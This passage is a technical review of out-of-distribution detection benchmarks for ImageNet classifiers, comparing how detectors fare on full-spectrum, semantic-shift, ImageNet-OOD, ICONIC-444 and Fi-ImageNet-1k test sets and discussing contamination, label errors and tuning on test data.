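A monitor that does well on NINCO may be detecting new classes or just unfamiliar photographs. Zhang and colleagues' test with unfamiliar images of known classes, which they call "full-spectrum", partly supplies the missing control group. It keeps the same unknown sets and adds three sets of known images:

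- ImageNet-C has corrupted photographs, and the test uses 10,000 of them, spread over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of 200 classes in other styles.
- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newly collected images of all 1,000 classes.

The known test set then consists of 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50,000 unfamiliar images. In recent work, Dai and colleagues report full-spectrum results alongside the standard ones.

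*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives results for many monitors on a ResNet-50. The table shows four of them, with AUROC averaged over SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. ReAct caps unusually high activations. RAS, the paper's own method, replaces an image's activations, from largest to smallest, with the average values for training images. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient computed from the classifier's output. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the numbers of images, because AUROC is an average over pairs of images.

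| Monitor | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Unfamiliar known images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 87.2% | 73.6% | 61% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 70.3% | 56% |
| GradNorm | 83.3% | 75.2% | 68% |
| MSP | 81.6% | 67.7% | 55% |

All four lose between 8 and 16 points, and GradNorm moves from third place to first. The last column, which is more revealing than the combined score, shows that MSP and RAS are barely better than chance at distinguishing unknown classes from unfamiliar images of known classes. On the near sets alone, MSP's figure is about 47%, so it ranks the known-class image as more novel slightly more often than not.

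These results don't prove that the monitors react to the source of ordinary photographs. Only a fifth of the added images are newly collected photographs, and the rest are corrupted or in unusual styles. ImageNet-V2 alone would be a closer control for tests like NINCO, which compares one collection of photographs with others.

As with the line drawings discussed earlier, many of the rejections that the full-spectrum test penalises would prevent wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of the ordinary images correctly but only 54.4% of the combined set, which implies that it gets about 35% of the unfamiliar images right.

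Another gap in the full-spectrum test is that its known images include corrupted and restyled ones but its unknown images do not. A monitor that rejects anything unusual therefore loses points on the known images and can't gain any on the unknown ones. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, correct this by dividing ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones, placing closely related classes in opposite groups. Dalmatians are known, for example, and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. They then divide ImageNet-C, -R and -V2 the same way, so that both groups contain ordinary and unfamiliar images.

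They tested nine monitors based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Adding the unfamiliar images lowered AUROC for all nine, by 3.7 to 7.3 points, and left their ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.90. These drops are smaller than those on the ResNet-50, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the classifier and the unknown classes both differ. Still, the stable ranking suggests that some of the reordering in the full-spectrum test comes from its one-sided design.

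Noda and colleagues also built tests from images whose conditions changed naturally. One test uses satellite photographs of different types of building and land use, taken in different years. The nine monitors scored between 51.4% and 56.4%, close to guessing, although the CLIP classifiers in the study also identified at most 41% of the known types correctly.

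## Unknown classes taken from the same larger collection

The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k were selected from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 21,000 classes whose images were gathered in much the same way. A researcher can therefore test a trained ImageNet-1k classifier on unknown classes from the rest of ImageNet-21k. This is like splitting ImageNet-21k by label, except that the classifier's training has already determined which classes are known. The test keeps the scale and convenience of a merged benchmark, but the source of the images changes much less. Zhang and colleagues do something similar on a small scale when they test CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100, because both datasets come from a larger collection, Tiny Images.

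The hard part is choosing the unknown classes. ImageNet-21k contains "bear" as well as ImageNet-1k's "brown bear", and thousands of its other classes resemble the known ones to widely varying degrees.

### Distance in the WordNet tree

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, choose by position in WordNet. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark starts from a processed version of ImageNet-21k that leaves out small classes and keeps about 11,000. In WordNet's hierarchy, or tree, an elephant is a placental mammal, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. The distance d between two classes is the number of steps from one to the other along the tree. The total distance of an unknown class u from the known classes k₁ to k₁₀₀₀ is

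D(u) = d(u, k₁) + d(u, k₂) + … + d(u, k₁₀₀₀)

Vaze and colleagues sort the candidates by D and select 1,000 near classes as the hard set and 1,000 distant ones as the easy set, with 50,000 test images in each.

Summing the distances to all the known classes can hide a very close resemblance to one of them. Suppose a classifier knows three dog breeds and the violin. In the class tree, the breeds are under "dog", which is under "animal", and the violin is under "instrument", which is under "object". "Animal" and "object" meet at the root. A cat, directly under "animal", is 3 steps from each breed and 5 from the violin, for a total of 14. A viola, directly under "instrument", is 6 steps from each breed and 2 from the violin, for a total of 20. The cat's lower total makes it the harder class by this measure, although a viola looks almost exactly like a violin.

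The benchmark also splits three specialised datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, using visible features instead of a dictionary. Each bird photograph comes with labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaging these labels over a species' photographs gives its profile, and an unknown species is hard if its profile resembles a known species' profile.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit as the monitor's score. Unlike MSP, this score depends on the overall level of the logits.

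| Test | Known classes | Easy / hard unknown classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 32 / 68 | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 / 30 | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 78.7% | 72.8% |

On ImageNet, the hard set lowers AUROC by 5.9 points, and by 5.3 points for a more elaborate method called ARPL. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered it by only about 0.6 points. Openness is therefore a weak indicator of difficulty here too.

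Contamination may account for part of the ImageNet gap. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the hard set's images. If the monitor ranks those images like ordinary known ones, its AUROC on the remaining images is about 89%, since 0.584 × 89 + 0.416 × 50 = 72.8. Contamination would then explain the whole gap if 26% of the easy set's images also contained known objects. The audit did not cover the easy set, so the true share is uncertain. Contamination is a much less likely explanation for the birds and aircraft, where AUROC is 8 to 9 points lower on the hard sets.

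### Accurate classifiers and unknown classes

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. On the older, smaller tests, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. That figure combines results from easy datasets such as MNIST and difficult ones such as TinyImageNet, which would produce a high correlation even if accuracy made no difference within a dataset. On ImageNet, where every network was tested on the same images, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy one. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

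Vaze and colleagues provide better evidence by training the same small network more carefully. They trained it for longer, altered the training images in more varied ways, and used label smoothing, which trains the network to have slightly less than 100% confidence in the right answer.

| Test | MSP, earlier training | MSP, improved training | Maximum logit, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
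| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

The first column contains the MSP results of Neal and colleagues, which many later papers used as their baseline. A gain of 22 points on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the variation between random splits. When Vaze and colleagues gave the strongest version of ARPL and the maximum logit the same improved training, their averages over the six standard tests differed by 0.03 points. Papers often left out the accuracy of their classifiers, so much of the progress they reported may have come from better training rather than better detection of new classes.

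They explain the link by saying that a network trained well enough becomes calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A calibrated network should therefore be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. But calibration concerns the known classes, and nothing guarantees that the network will be less confident on an unknown class. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks that could not detect dogs was 95% accurate.

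The link between accuracy and detection is also looser among strong classifiers of different designs. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, compared 525 ImageNet classifiers. The correlation between their rankings by accuracy and by detection was 0.65 overall, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth. Zhang and colleagues expected two vision transformers with 81% accuracy to detect unknown classes better than a ResNet-50 with 76%, but found no noticeable advantage. They suspect that the monitors, mostly designed for networks like ResNet, suit transformers badly.

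### Difficulty graded separately for each classifier

Galil and colleagues object to any fixed set of hard classes, because what is hard for one classifier may be easy for another. Their example is ImageNet-O, whose makers picked images that fool a ResNet-50 with MSP. All the other classifiers in the comparison did better on it than ResNet-50, which reflects how the images were picked more than the quality of ResNet-50.

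They therefore build a new test for every combination of classifier and monitor score.

1. Remove the known classes from ImageNet-21k, along with their broader and narrower terms, duplicates, and objects that usually appear together with a known one, such as a pool table with a pool ball.
2. Take 200 images of each remaining class. Run the classifier on 150 of them and average its confidence. High confidence in an unknown class means that the monitor will struggle to detect it.
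3. Sort the classes by average confidence and form every possible run of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Pick eleven runs at equal intervals, from level 0 (easiest) to level 10 (hardest), and test the monitor on the 50 unused images of each class.

At level 10, all the classifiers did little better than guessing. This is partly a result of the method, since level 10 consists of the classes that the classifier was most confident about. Most unknown classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, which supports the claim that difficulty varies between models. A few classes were hard for nearly all the classifiers. For example, the viceroy butterfly differs from the monarch, a known class, by a black line across its hindwing, and every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

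The ranking of the classifiers changed little between neighbouring levels, but the rank correlation between the easiest and hardest levels was only 0.38. The effect of switching monitors can also depend on difficulty. For the best classifier, a vision transformer called ViT-L/32-384, replacing MSP with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. The same switch lowered AUROC for some other classifiers.

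Zhang and colleagues reject this design for general comparisons. Two monitors on the same classifier are tested on different images at the same level, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and grading requires running the classifier on nearly all of ImageNet-21k. The lack of comparability affects one of Galil and colleagues' own results. They report that the maximum logit does worse than MSP on most classifiers, contrary to Vaze and colleagues' advice, but they tested the two scores on different groups of classes.

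Galil and colleagues defend comparisons at the two extremes. Suppose classifier A has an AUROC of 60% on its own hardest group, Z, and classifier B has 55% on its own hardest group, K. No group is harder for A than Z, so A must score at least 60% on K and beats B there. The argument is sound if the classes with the highest average confidence are also those with the lowest AUROC, which is roughly but not exactly true. It doesn't show that A beats B on Z, where B might score 70%. No such argument supports comparisons at the nine levels in between.

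This kind of grading is more useful to a developer who has already chosen a classifier and wants to know which new classes it will miss. A fixed set of images is safer for ranking monitors.

### Newer monitors lose their lead

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built such a fixed set by hand. They wanted the photographs of unknown classes to look like ImageNet's but contain no known objects. They removed the known classes and all their broader and narrower terms. They then removed every living thing, because WordNet doesn't link some overlapping classes, such as "herbivore" and cattle, a known class.

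That left 5,074 classes. Checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so they compared only classes that share a direct parent with a known class, as "oven" and "coffee maker" do with "microwave". This left 13,831 pairs, which they judged from example images. They avoided pairs such as viola and violin, and excluded "aqualung" because nearly all its photographs show a scuba diver. Choosing the classes took 20 hours, and a final check of the images took six. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. None of these are animal classes, while ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred dog breeds alone, so the known and unknown images still differ broadly in subject.

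The table compares AUROC, averaged over 13 networks, on this set and on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different collection. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the activations are. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

| Monitor | OpenImage-O | Gain over MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Gain over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | – | 79.8% | – |
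| Maximum logit | 87.9% | +3.3 | 80.5% | +0.7 |
| ViM | 88.9% | +4.3 | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| ASH | 90.1% | +5.5 | 79.5% | −0.3 |

None of the eight newer monitors in the study beat MSP by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD, and three did far worse.

The two sets differ in their classes as well as their source, so the table alone doesn't prove that the newer monitors were detecting the source. The same ambiguity affected ODIN's gains on shrunken photographs. But Yang and colleagues add several pieces of evidence that suggest the monitors respond to appearance. Among the images on which ViM and MSP disagreed most, they found that ViM tends to reject pictures that look like textures, and ASH those that look like text. Both kinds seemed more common in OpenImage-O.

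They also compared images of new classes with images of known classes in unfamiliar styles, taken from ImageNet-R. To make the comparison fair, they sorted both sets into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, as measured by a network trained without labels on another collection. At equal distances, ViM, ReAct and a third newer monitor detected unfamiliar styles more easily than new classes. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

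Another check attached monitors to networks with random weights, which have never learned any classes, so the monitors should score about 50% on everything. They did score about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that no crude feature sets its photographs apart from ImageNet's. But they tended to reject blurred photographs of known classes and to rate noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues didn't run this check on OpenImage-O, where it could have shown whether monitors could detect a difference in source even with an untrained network.

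Because the monitors are sensitive to appearance, they also reject correct predictions on known classes. The next table shows how many of these each monitor rejects when it is set to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images.

| Monitor | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Other styles (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
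| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |

The three have similar results on ordinary photographs, but on corrupted ones ViM rejects 85 of every 100 correct answers. The table counts only images that the classifier got right, so none of these rejections prevents a mistake.

Even the maximum logit's small remaining gain comes from an unexpected place. AUROC over all known images is a weighted average of two parts, one for the images that the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong:

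AUROC = accuracy × AUROC(correct) + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC(incorrect)

With 76% accuracy, Yang and colleagues' figures give

MSP: 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2%

maximum logit: 0.76 × 86.3 + 0.24 × 61.8 = 80.4%

The maximum logit is slightly worse than MSP at separating correct predictions from unknown classes. It does better on a test for new classes only because it gives misclassified known images higher familiarity scores, and those images do show known classes. MSP is preferable for catching wrong predictions, and it led by 2.8 points when Yang and colleagues scored the monitors that way.

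### Unknown classes already seen in pretraining

The developers of many classifiers first train a network on a larger collection and then adapt it to the known classes. If that collection is ImageNet-21k, the network has already learned the "unknown" classes and their labels.

Pretraining can expose a model to the classes that are meant to be unknown. Vaze and colleagues noticed this problem when a vision transformer didn't fit the trend they had found between accuracy and detection. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, including classes from both the easy and hard sets of unknowns. For the bird, car and aircraft datasets, they avoided the usual ImageNet pretraining because ImageNet overlaps with those datasets. They started instead from a network trained without labels on photographs of places.

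The clearest measurement comes from Galil and colleagues, who compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in whether they had pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Pretraining improved detection, and at levels 0 to 3 it helped more than any other training technique they compared. Their unknown classes also come from ImageNet-21k, so familiarity could have inflated the scores, but the improvement could also come from better features learned from more training data. The results for vision transformers leave the same doubt. Transformers trained with the original recipe, which includes ImageNet-21k, were among the best in Galil and colleagues' comparison, whereas the ready-made transformers Zhang and colleagues tested, pretrained on ImageNet-1k, had no advantage. However, the two studies used different networks and different unknown classes.

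*ICONIC-444* criticises ImageNet-OOD on the ground that pretraining artificially inflates scores, but does not measure by how much. Separating the effect of familiarity with the test classes from the effect of better features would require pretraining the same network twice on equal amounts of data, once with the test classes and once without them.

It is harder to check whether CLIP has already seen the unknown classes, because nobody labelled its captioned web images by class. In Galil and colleagues' tests, the best CLIP model outperformed 96% of the other classifiers on average over all difficulty levels, but its lead shrank as difficulty rose, and at level 10 it fell below the median. Evidently, having seen a class before does not ensure that a monitor can detect it. Galil and colleagues suggest that CLIP confuses classes with similar descriptions, such as two that both contain the word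 "butterfly". In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CLIP did much better than an ordinary classifier on far unknowns but had no clear advantage on near ones. DINOv2, a network trained on a very large image collection without labels, did better on both.

Some monitors built on CLIP also use names for classes outside the known list. In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that "unknown" in this research often means only that the method was given no images of the class, though the class's name may be available. One method they describe uses a prompt for three categories that look like a horse and treats the answers as likely unknowns.

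Training with outside images can create a similar overlap. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about a large set of extra images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that this method performed almost perfectly on tests that merged CIFAR-10 with other datasets, but poorly on large tests, including the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The paper attributes most of the success on the CIFAR-10 tests to the extra training images, which produced activations similar to those of the test images.

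Some researchers want the pretraining data to overlap with the unknown classes. In *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery*, Wen and Brbić (2024) sort unlabelled images into known and new classes, first clustering them by the activations of a large pretrained model. They rely on that model to separate classes absent from the labelled data. Testing with the model is realistic for a product that uses the same one, as long as the new classes it encounters are common enough to have appeared in pretraining. The score may overstate how well the product would detect a newly designed vehicle or an undescribed species.

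### A collection made to be split

*ICONIC-444*, published in January 2026, contains photographs of 3.1 million objects, taken specifically for tests of this kind. The photographs come from a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, in which a vibrating conveyor feeds small objects onto a chute and a camera photographs them in free fall against a blue background. The researchers ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine after each run, and photographed each object only once. There are 387 food classes and 57 others, such as glass, stones and cigarette butts. Fifty-three classes consist of items the researchers damaged on purpose, for example by drilling holes in pasta.

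The source is therefore nearly constant, and testers can choose how similar the classes are. The paper defines four tasks, whose known classes are, respectively, 7 classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, and 324 kinds of undamaged food. Near unknowns are the remaining food classes, and far unknowns are non-food objects. The "near" category is still broad, covering 380 classes from nuts to sweets in the almond task. The paper also adds photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures as "extreme" unknowns, so that part of the benchmark is made by merging datasets.

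Two kinds of network reached 93% to 96% accuracy on the known classes. The table gives FPR@95 for four of the 22 monitors, averaged over both networks and all four tasks. Gram examines how features in the network's intermediate layers occur together.

| Monitor | Near: other food | Far: non-food | Extreme: other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
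| ASH (better version) | 62.5% | 49.6% | 55.7% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

Gram was the best monitor in every column, but its results show how much a merged test can overstate a monitor's ability to detect unknown classes. It rejected nearly every photograph from another collection but accepted a fifth of the non-food objects that had fallen through the same machine. Stones and glass are already nothing like food, so the change of source probably accounts for much of the difference. MSP did very little better when the source changed, and accepted more than half of the ordinary photographs, although they look nothing like a nut on a blue background.

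The paper also reports the share of unknown objects accepted when the monitor must accept 99% of the known ones, because a food producer can't afford to discard 5% of its good product. At that setting, Gram accepted 54.6% of the near unknowns and MSP accepted 87.8%.

The monitors rank very differently here than on ImageNet. On Zhang and colleagues' near unknowns, ASH had an AUROC of 78.2%, MSP 76.0% and Gram 61.7%. On the near unknowns here, Gram had 88.1%, MSP 79.9% and the better version of ASH 78.9%. *ICONIC-444* attributes the difference to the uniform photographs, which give each known class more consistent activations and so favour monitors that detect unusual activations. It also notes that researchers often developed methods like ASH on ImageNet.

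Even Gram makes mistakes that similarity between classes does not explain. In the almond task, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the almond products, it accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts and 93.4% of rye flakes, but also 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

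## Unknown objects found inside ImageNet's own validation set

One machine took all the photographs in *ICONIC-444*, so they share a source. ImageNet can also supply unknown images from its own source, because some of its labels are wrong. Its 50,000 validation photographs usually serve as the known test set, but a few show things outside all 1,000 classes, such as a tayra (a weasel-like animal) labelled "weasel". In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues gather 655 such photographs and test whether monitors on ordinary ImageNet classifiers reject them. The known and unknown images come from the same source, as in a split benchmark, but nobody has to retrain the classifier.

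### How unknown objects passed the original check

ImageNet's builders searched the web for each class name and paid workers to check the results. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that each worker saw the description of one class with a grid of photographs, and picked the ones that contained that class. The workers did not know what the other classes were and never chose between labels, so they could easily accept a photograph of a similar object.

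*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that 6% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife photographs were mislabelled, and that some had no correct ImageNet label. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained no ImageNet object.

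These annotators could mark an image as showing no ImageNet class, or mark an object as "Not sure". Rozumnyi and colleagues started from the 2,597 images left without a class, 474 marked as showing none and 2,123 with an object marked "Not sure". That is more than the about 1,900 images that make up the 3.8%, perhaps because the annotators were still revising their work.

### From 2,597 candidates to 655 unknowns

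New annotators then examined every candidate with five kinds of evidence:

- a description from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, which either picked an ImageNet class or gave a specific name of its own
- reverse image search, which can lead to the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that an image-text model such as CLIP ranked closest to the image
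- the classes that the earlier annotators had often substituted for that label.

It was reasonable to treat the model's description as evidence rather than as a final answer. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed annotators the answers of an older model, GPT-4o, on difficult images. The annotators adopted them wholly or partly in only about half the cases.

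Two annotators judged each image independently. To call it unknown, an annotator had to name the object and find no ImageNet object anywhere in the picture. A verdict was final if both agreed. Otherwise, a third annotator joined them, and they left the image out of the test as ambiguous unless all three reached the same verdict. One image they judged unknown shows a Denison barb, a fish, but its ImageNet label is "electric ray".

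| Earlier annotators' mark | Images | Verified unknown | Known class after all | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| **Total** | **2,597** | **655** | **962** | **980** |

Even among the images that trained annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 42% contained an object from a known class. A test that used these images as unknowns without further checking would have been badly contaminated.

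The 655 photographs show 522 different kinds of thing, most of which appear only once. This may be because Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename a class with frequent errors rather than discard its images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that every validation image in the class "canoe" shows a kayak. If annotators rename that class "kayak", all its images count as known, whereas a single kayak among fifty canoes would count as unknown.

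### Scores on one strong classifier

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared their set with 14 others, using EVA02-L, a model that classifies 91.5% of known images correctly. They ran 21 monitors on each set and reported the best result, so the monitor differs from row to row in this table.

| Unknown set | Images | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
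| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard (the hard Semantic Shift set) | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

At the usual threshold, the best monitor accepts about 426 of the 655 unknown objects. It accepts a far smaller share of NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, whose builders also checked their images for known objects. Contamination with known objects inflates some of the figures for other datasets. On 208 SSB-hard images that passed Bitterwolf and colleagues' audit, FPR@95 was 24.0% instead of 33.1%, and on a similar sample of IN1k-OOD it was 35.7% instead of 48.2%.

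By AUROC, however, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, the new set is slightly easier than IN1k-OOD.

With so few images, chance matters more than on the larger sets. The standard error of a share p measured on n images is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 655) = 1.9 percentage points

The 95% margin is therefore about 3.7 points, and it stays under 3.9 points whatever the score. That is small compared with the gaps between sets, but too large to rank the best monitors reliably, since the top two differ by less than 3 points on every classifier tested. The margin accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, not for the annotators' decisions about which images to include.

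Changing the classifier hardly helps. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 30 classifiers, and the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B. That network was pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, and only its final layer was trained on the ImageNet classes.

### Giving the model the right name

Image-text models allow a more revealing test, because they can compare a photograph with any name. Rozumnyi and colleagues used eight of them, none adapted to ImageNet. Some of their monitors use a list of possible unknowns as well as the 1,000 known names, and compute

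familiarity = K / (K + U)

K is the sum of exp(100 × similarity) over the known names, and U is the same sum over the possible unknowns. Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 with "weasel" and 0.27 with "marten", the closest name on the list of unknowns. If the other names contribute almost nothing, familiarity is 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 95%, and the monitor probably accepts the image. If the list also contains "tayra", with a similarity of 0.32, familiarity falls to about 12%.

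The next table gives FPR@95 for different lists. SigLIP2-g is the model with the best results.

| Possible unknowns | Number of names | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| WordNet entries unlike any known class | 5,000 | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Lookalikes suggested by GPT-5.4 | about 19,600 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| WordNet entries and lookalikes together | about 24,600 | 58.8% | 51.2% |
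| The correct names of the 655 objects | 522 | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The researchers got the lookalikes by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 things that people could mistake for each known class, such as a ticket kiosk for a cash machine. No usable list brought FPR@95 below 51%. The correct names lowered it to 6.0%, but a developer cannot have them in advance.

The photographs therefore contain enough information for SigLIP2-g to recognise that most of the objects don't belong to a known class. When given the correct names, the eight models did better here than on ImageNet-OOD (17.0%) or SSB-hard (22.9%). These models have difficulty largely because they lack the right alternative names.

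*Fi-ImageNet-1k* attributes the remaining gap to names missing from the lists, but part of it may arise because the list of correct names is also short. Every extra name can match some known photographs and make them look less familiar, which requires a lower threshold. When the researchers raised the number of lookalikes from 20 to about 74 per class, FPR@95 rose slightly, to 60.9%. Adding the 522 correct names to the 19,600 lookalikes would separate the two causes. If FPR@95 stayed near 14%, missing names would be the main problem.

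The selection may also make the result with correct names look better than it should. An image entered the set only if annotators could name its object, often with help from GPT-5.4 or a web search. Objects that nobody can name from a photograph stayed among the ambiguous images.

The best list also depends on the unknowns. The lookalikes did better here, but on iNaturalist plants they gave an average FPR@95 of 40.4%, compared with 1.2% for the WordNet entries. A developer who doesn't know which unknowns will appear can't tell which list to prefer, although combining them gave the lowest average over the 13 other sets where the researchers compared the lists.

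### Why the set is hard

The known and unknown images both come from ImageNet's validation set, which removes some cues that a monitor could otherwise use to tell them apart. Unknowns from ImageNet-21k match the known test images less closely because they may differ in age: ImageNet's builders collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that some differences in appearance may remain even within the validation set.

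Many of the objects also closely resemble a known class. In 358 of the 655 images (54.7%), the annotators marked the object as a close sibling of the labelled class, such as a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The rest include a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a small waterfall labelled "valley".

With MSP computed from the known names alone, the eight image-text models had an average FPR@95 of 83.1% on the siblings and 75.6% on the rest, or 79.7% overall. The same monitor's FPR@95 on NINCO was 60.9%. Leaving out the siblings would therefore remove only about 4 of the 19 points between this set and NINCO. The paper gives no such breakdown for EVA02-L.

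A clear majority of ImageNet's workers had also accepted each image as an example of the wrong class, so the set contains the tayras that look most like weasels and the clouds that look most like wool. This selection could explain why even the images without a close sibling class are hard, but nobody has measured its effect.

New photographs of the same 522 kinds of object would separate the effect of how images were selected from the effect of where they came from. One group would come from ImageNet's own collection process, found under the correct names, and ImageNet-21k may already contain some of these. Another group would come from unrelated collections. Selection would be the likely reason if the first group were much easier to detect than the 655 originals, and the source would matter too if the second group were easier still.

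### Errors in the training labels

A classifier may also accept a tayra as a weasel because it was trained on tayras labelled "weasel". *Fi-ImageNet-1k* does not test this explanation, which is inferred from other work. ImageNet's builders checked the training images in the same way as the validation images, so the training set probably includes mislabelled tayras too. Kisel and colleagues found many wrong labels in the weasel-family classes of both sets, with tayras among the animals shown. If the training set had the same share of unknown objects as the validation set (655 in 50,000), it would contain about 17,000 of them.

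EVA02-L seems to have learned ImageNet's mistakes. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the original labels with corrected ones, GPT-5.4's measured accuracy rose by 5.1 points and EVA02-L's by only 0.05. On images whose single correct label differed from the original, EVA02-L was right 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1%, although EVA02-L is far more accurate overall. The comparison may favour GPT-5.4 somewhat, because the annotators saw suggestions from similar language models.

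Wrong training labels can weaken monitors. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with labels from careless human annotators. With 9% of the labels wrong, AUROC for a Mahalanobis monitor fell from 96.1% to 87.9%. But every mislabeled image still belonged to a known class, so the experiment did not cover unknown objects that carry a known label.

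Comparing classifiers suggests that training errors are not the whole explanation. The table gives FPR@95 for MSP on the image-text models and for the best of 21 monitors in the last three rows.

| Classifier | NINCO | SSB-hard | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text models (average of eight) | 60.9% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 51.4% | 64.4% |
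| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 33.1% | 65.0% |

The image-text models were not trained on ImageNet's labels for this task and ResNet-50 was trained only on them, but their results are nearly the same. Wrong training labels are therefore not necessary for a score near 80%. They could still explain some of EVA02-L's errors, since Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do.

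The table also suggests that EVA02-L's results exaggerate the gap between the new set and SSB-hard. The gap is 32 points for EVA02-L but only 7 for ResNet-50. EVA02-L had been trained with labels on ImageNet-21k, the source of SSB-hard's "unknown" classes, while ResNet-50 had not seen those classes.

To test the effect of the label errors directly, researchers could search ImageNet's training set for the 522 kinds, remove any images of them, and retrain the same network. For comparison, they would train another copy after removing the same number of correctly labelled images from the same classes. If only the first copy became better at rejecting the 655 photographs, the mislabelled training images would be part of the cause.

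## Tuning a monitor on the datasets used to test it

Most monitors have settings that developers must choose. ODIN needs a temperature and a size for its pixel changes, the box monitor needs a number of clusters, and every monitor needs a threshold. Some developers also combine several scores and fit a weight for each. Images of known classes are rarely enough to make these choices, so developers usually try different values on images of unknown classes too and keep the values that best separate known from unknown classes.

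For years, many of the unknown images used to tune monitors came from the test itself, as they did for ODIN. Zhang and colleagues list other papers that tuned on test data, and they provide a separate set of unknown images for tuning that shares no classes with the unknown images in the test.

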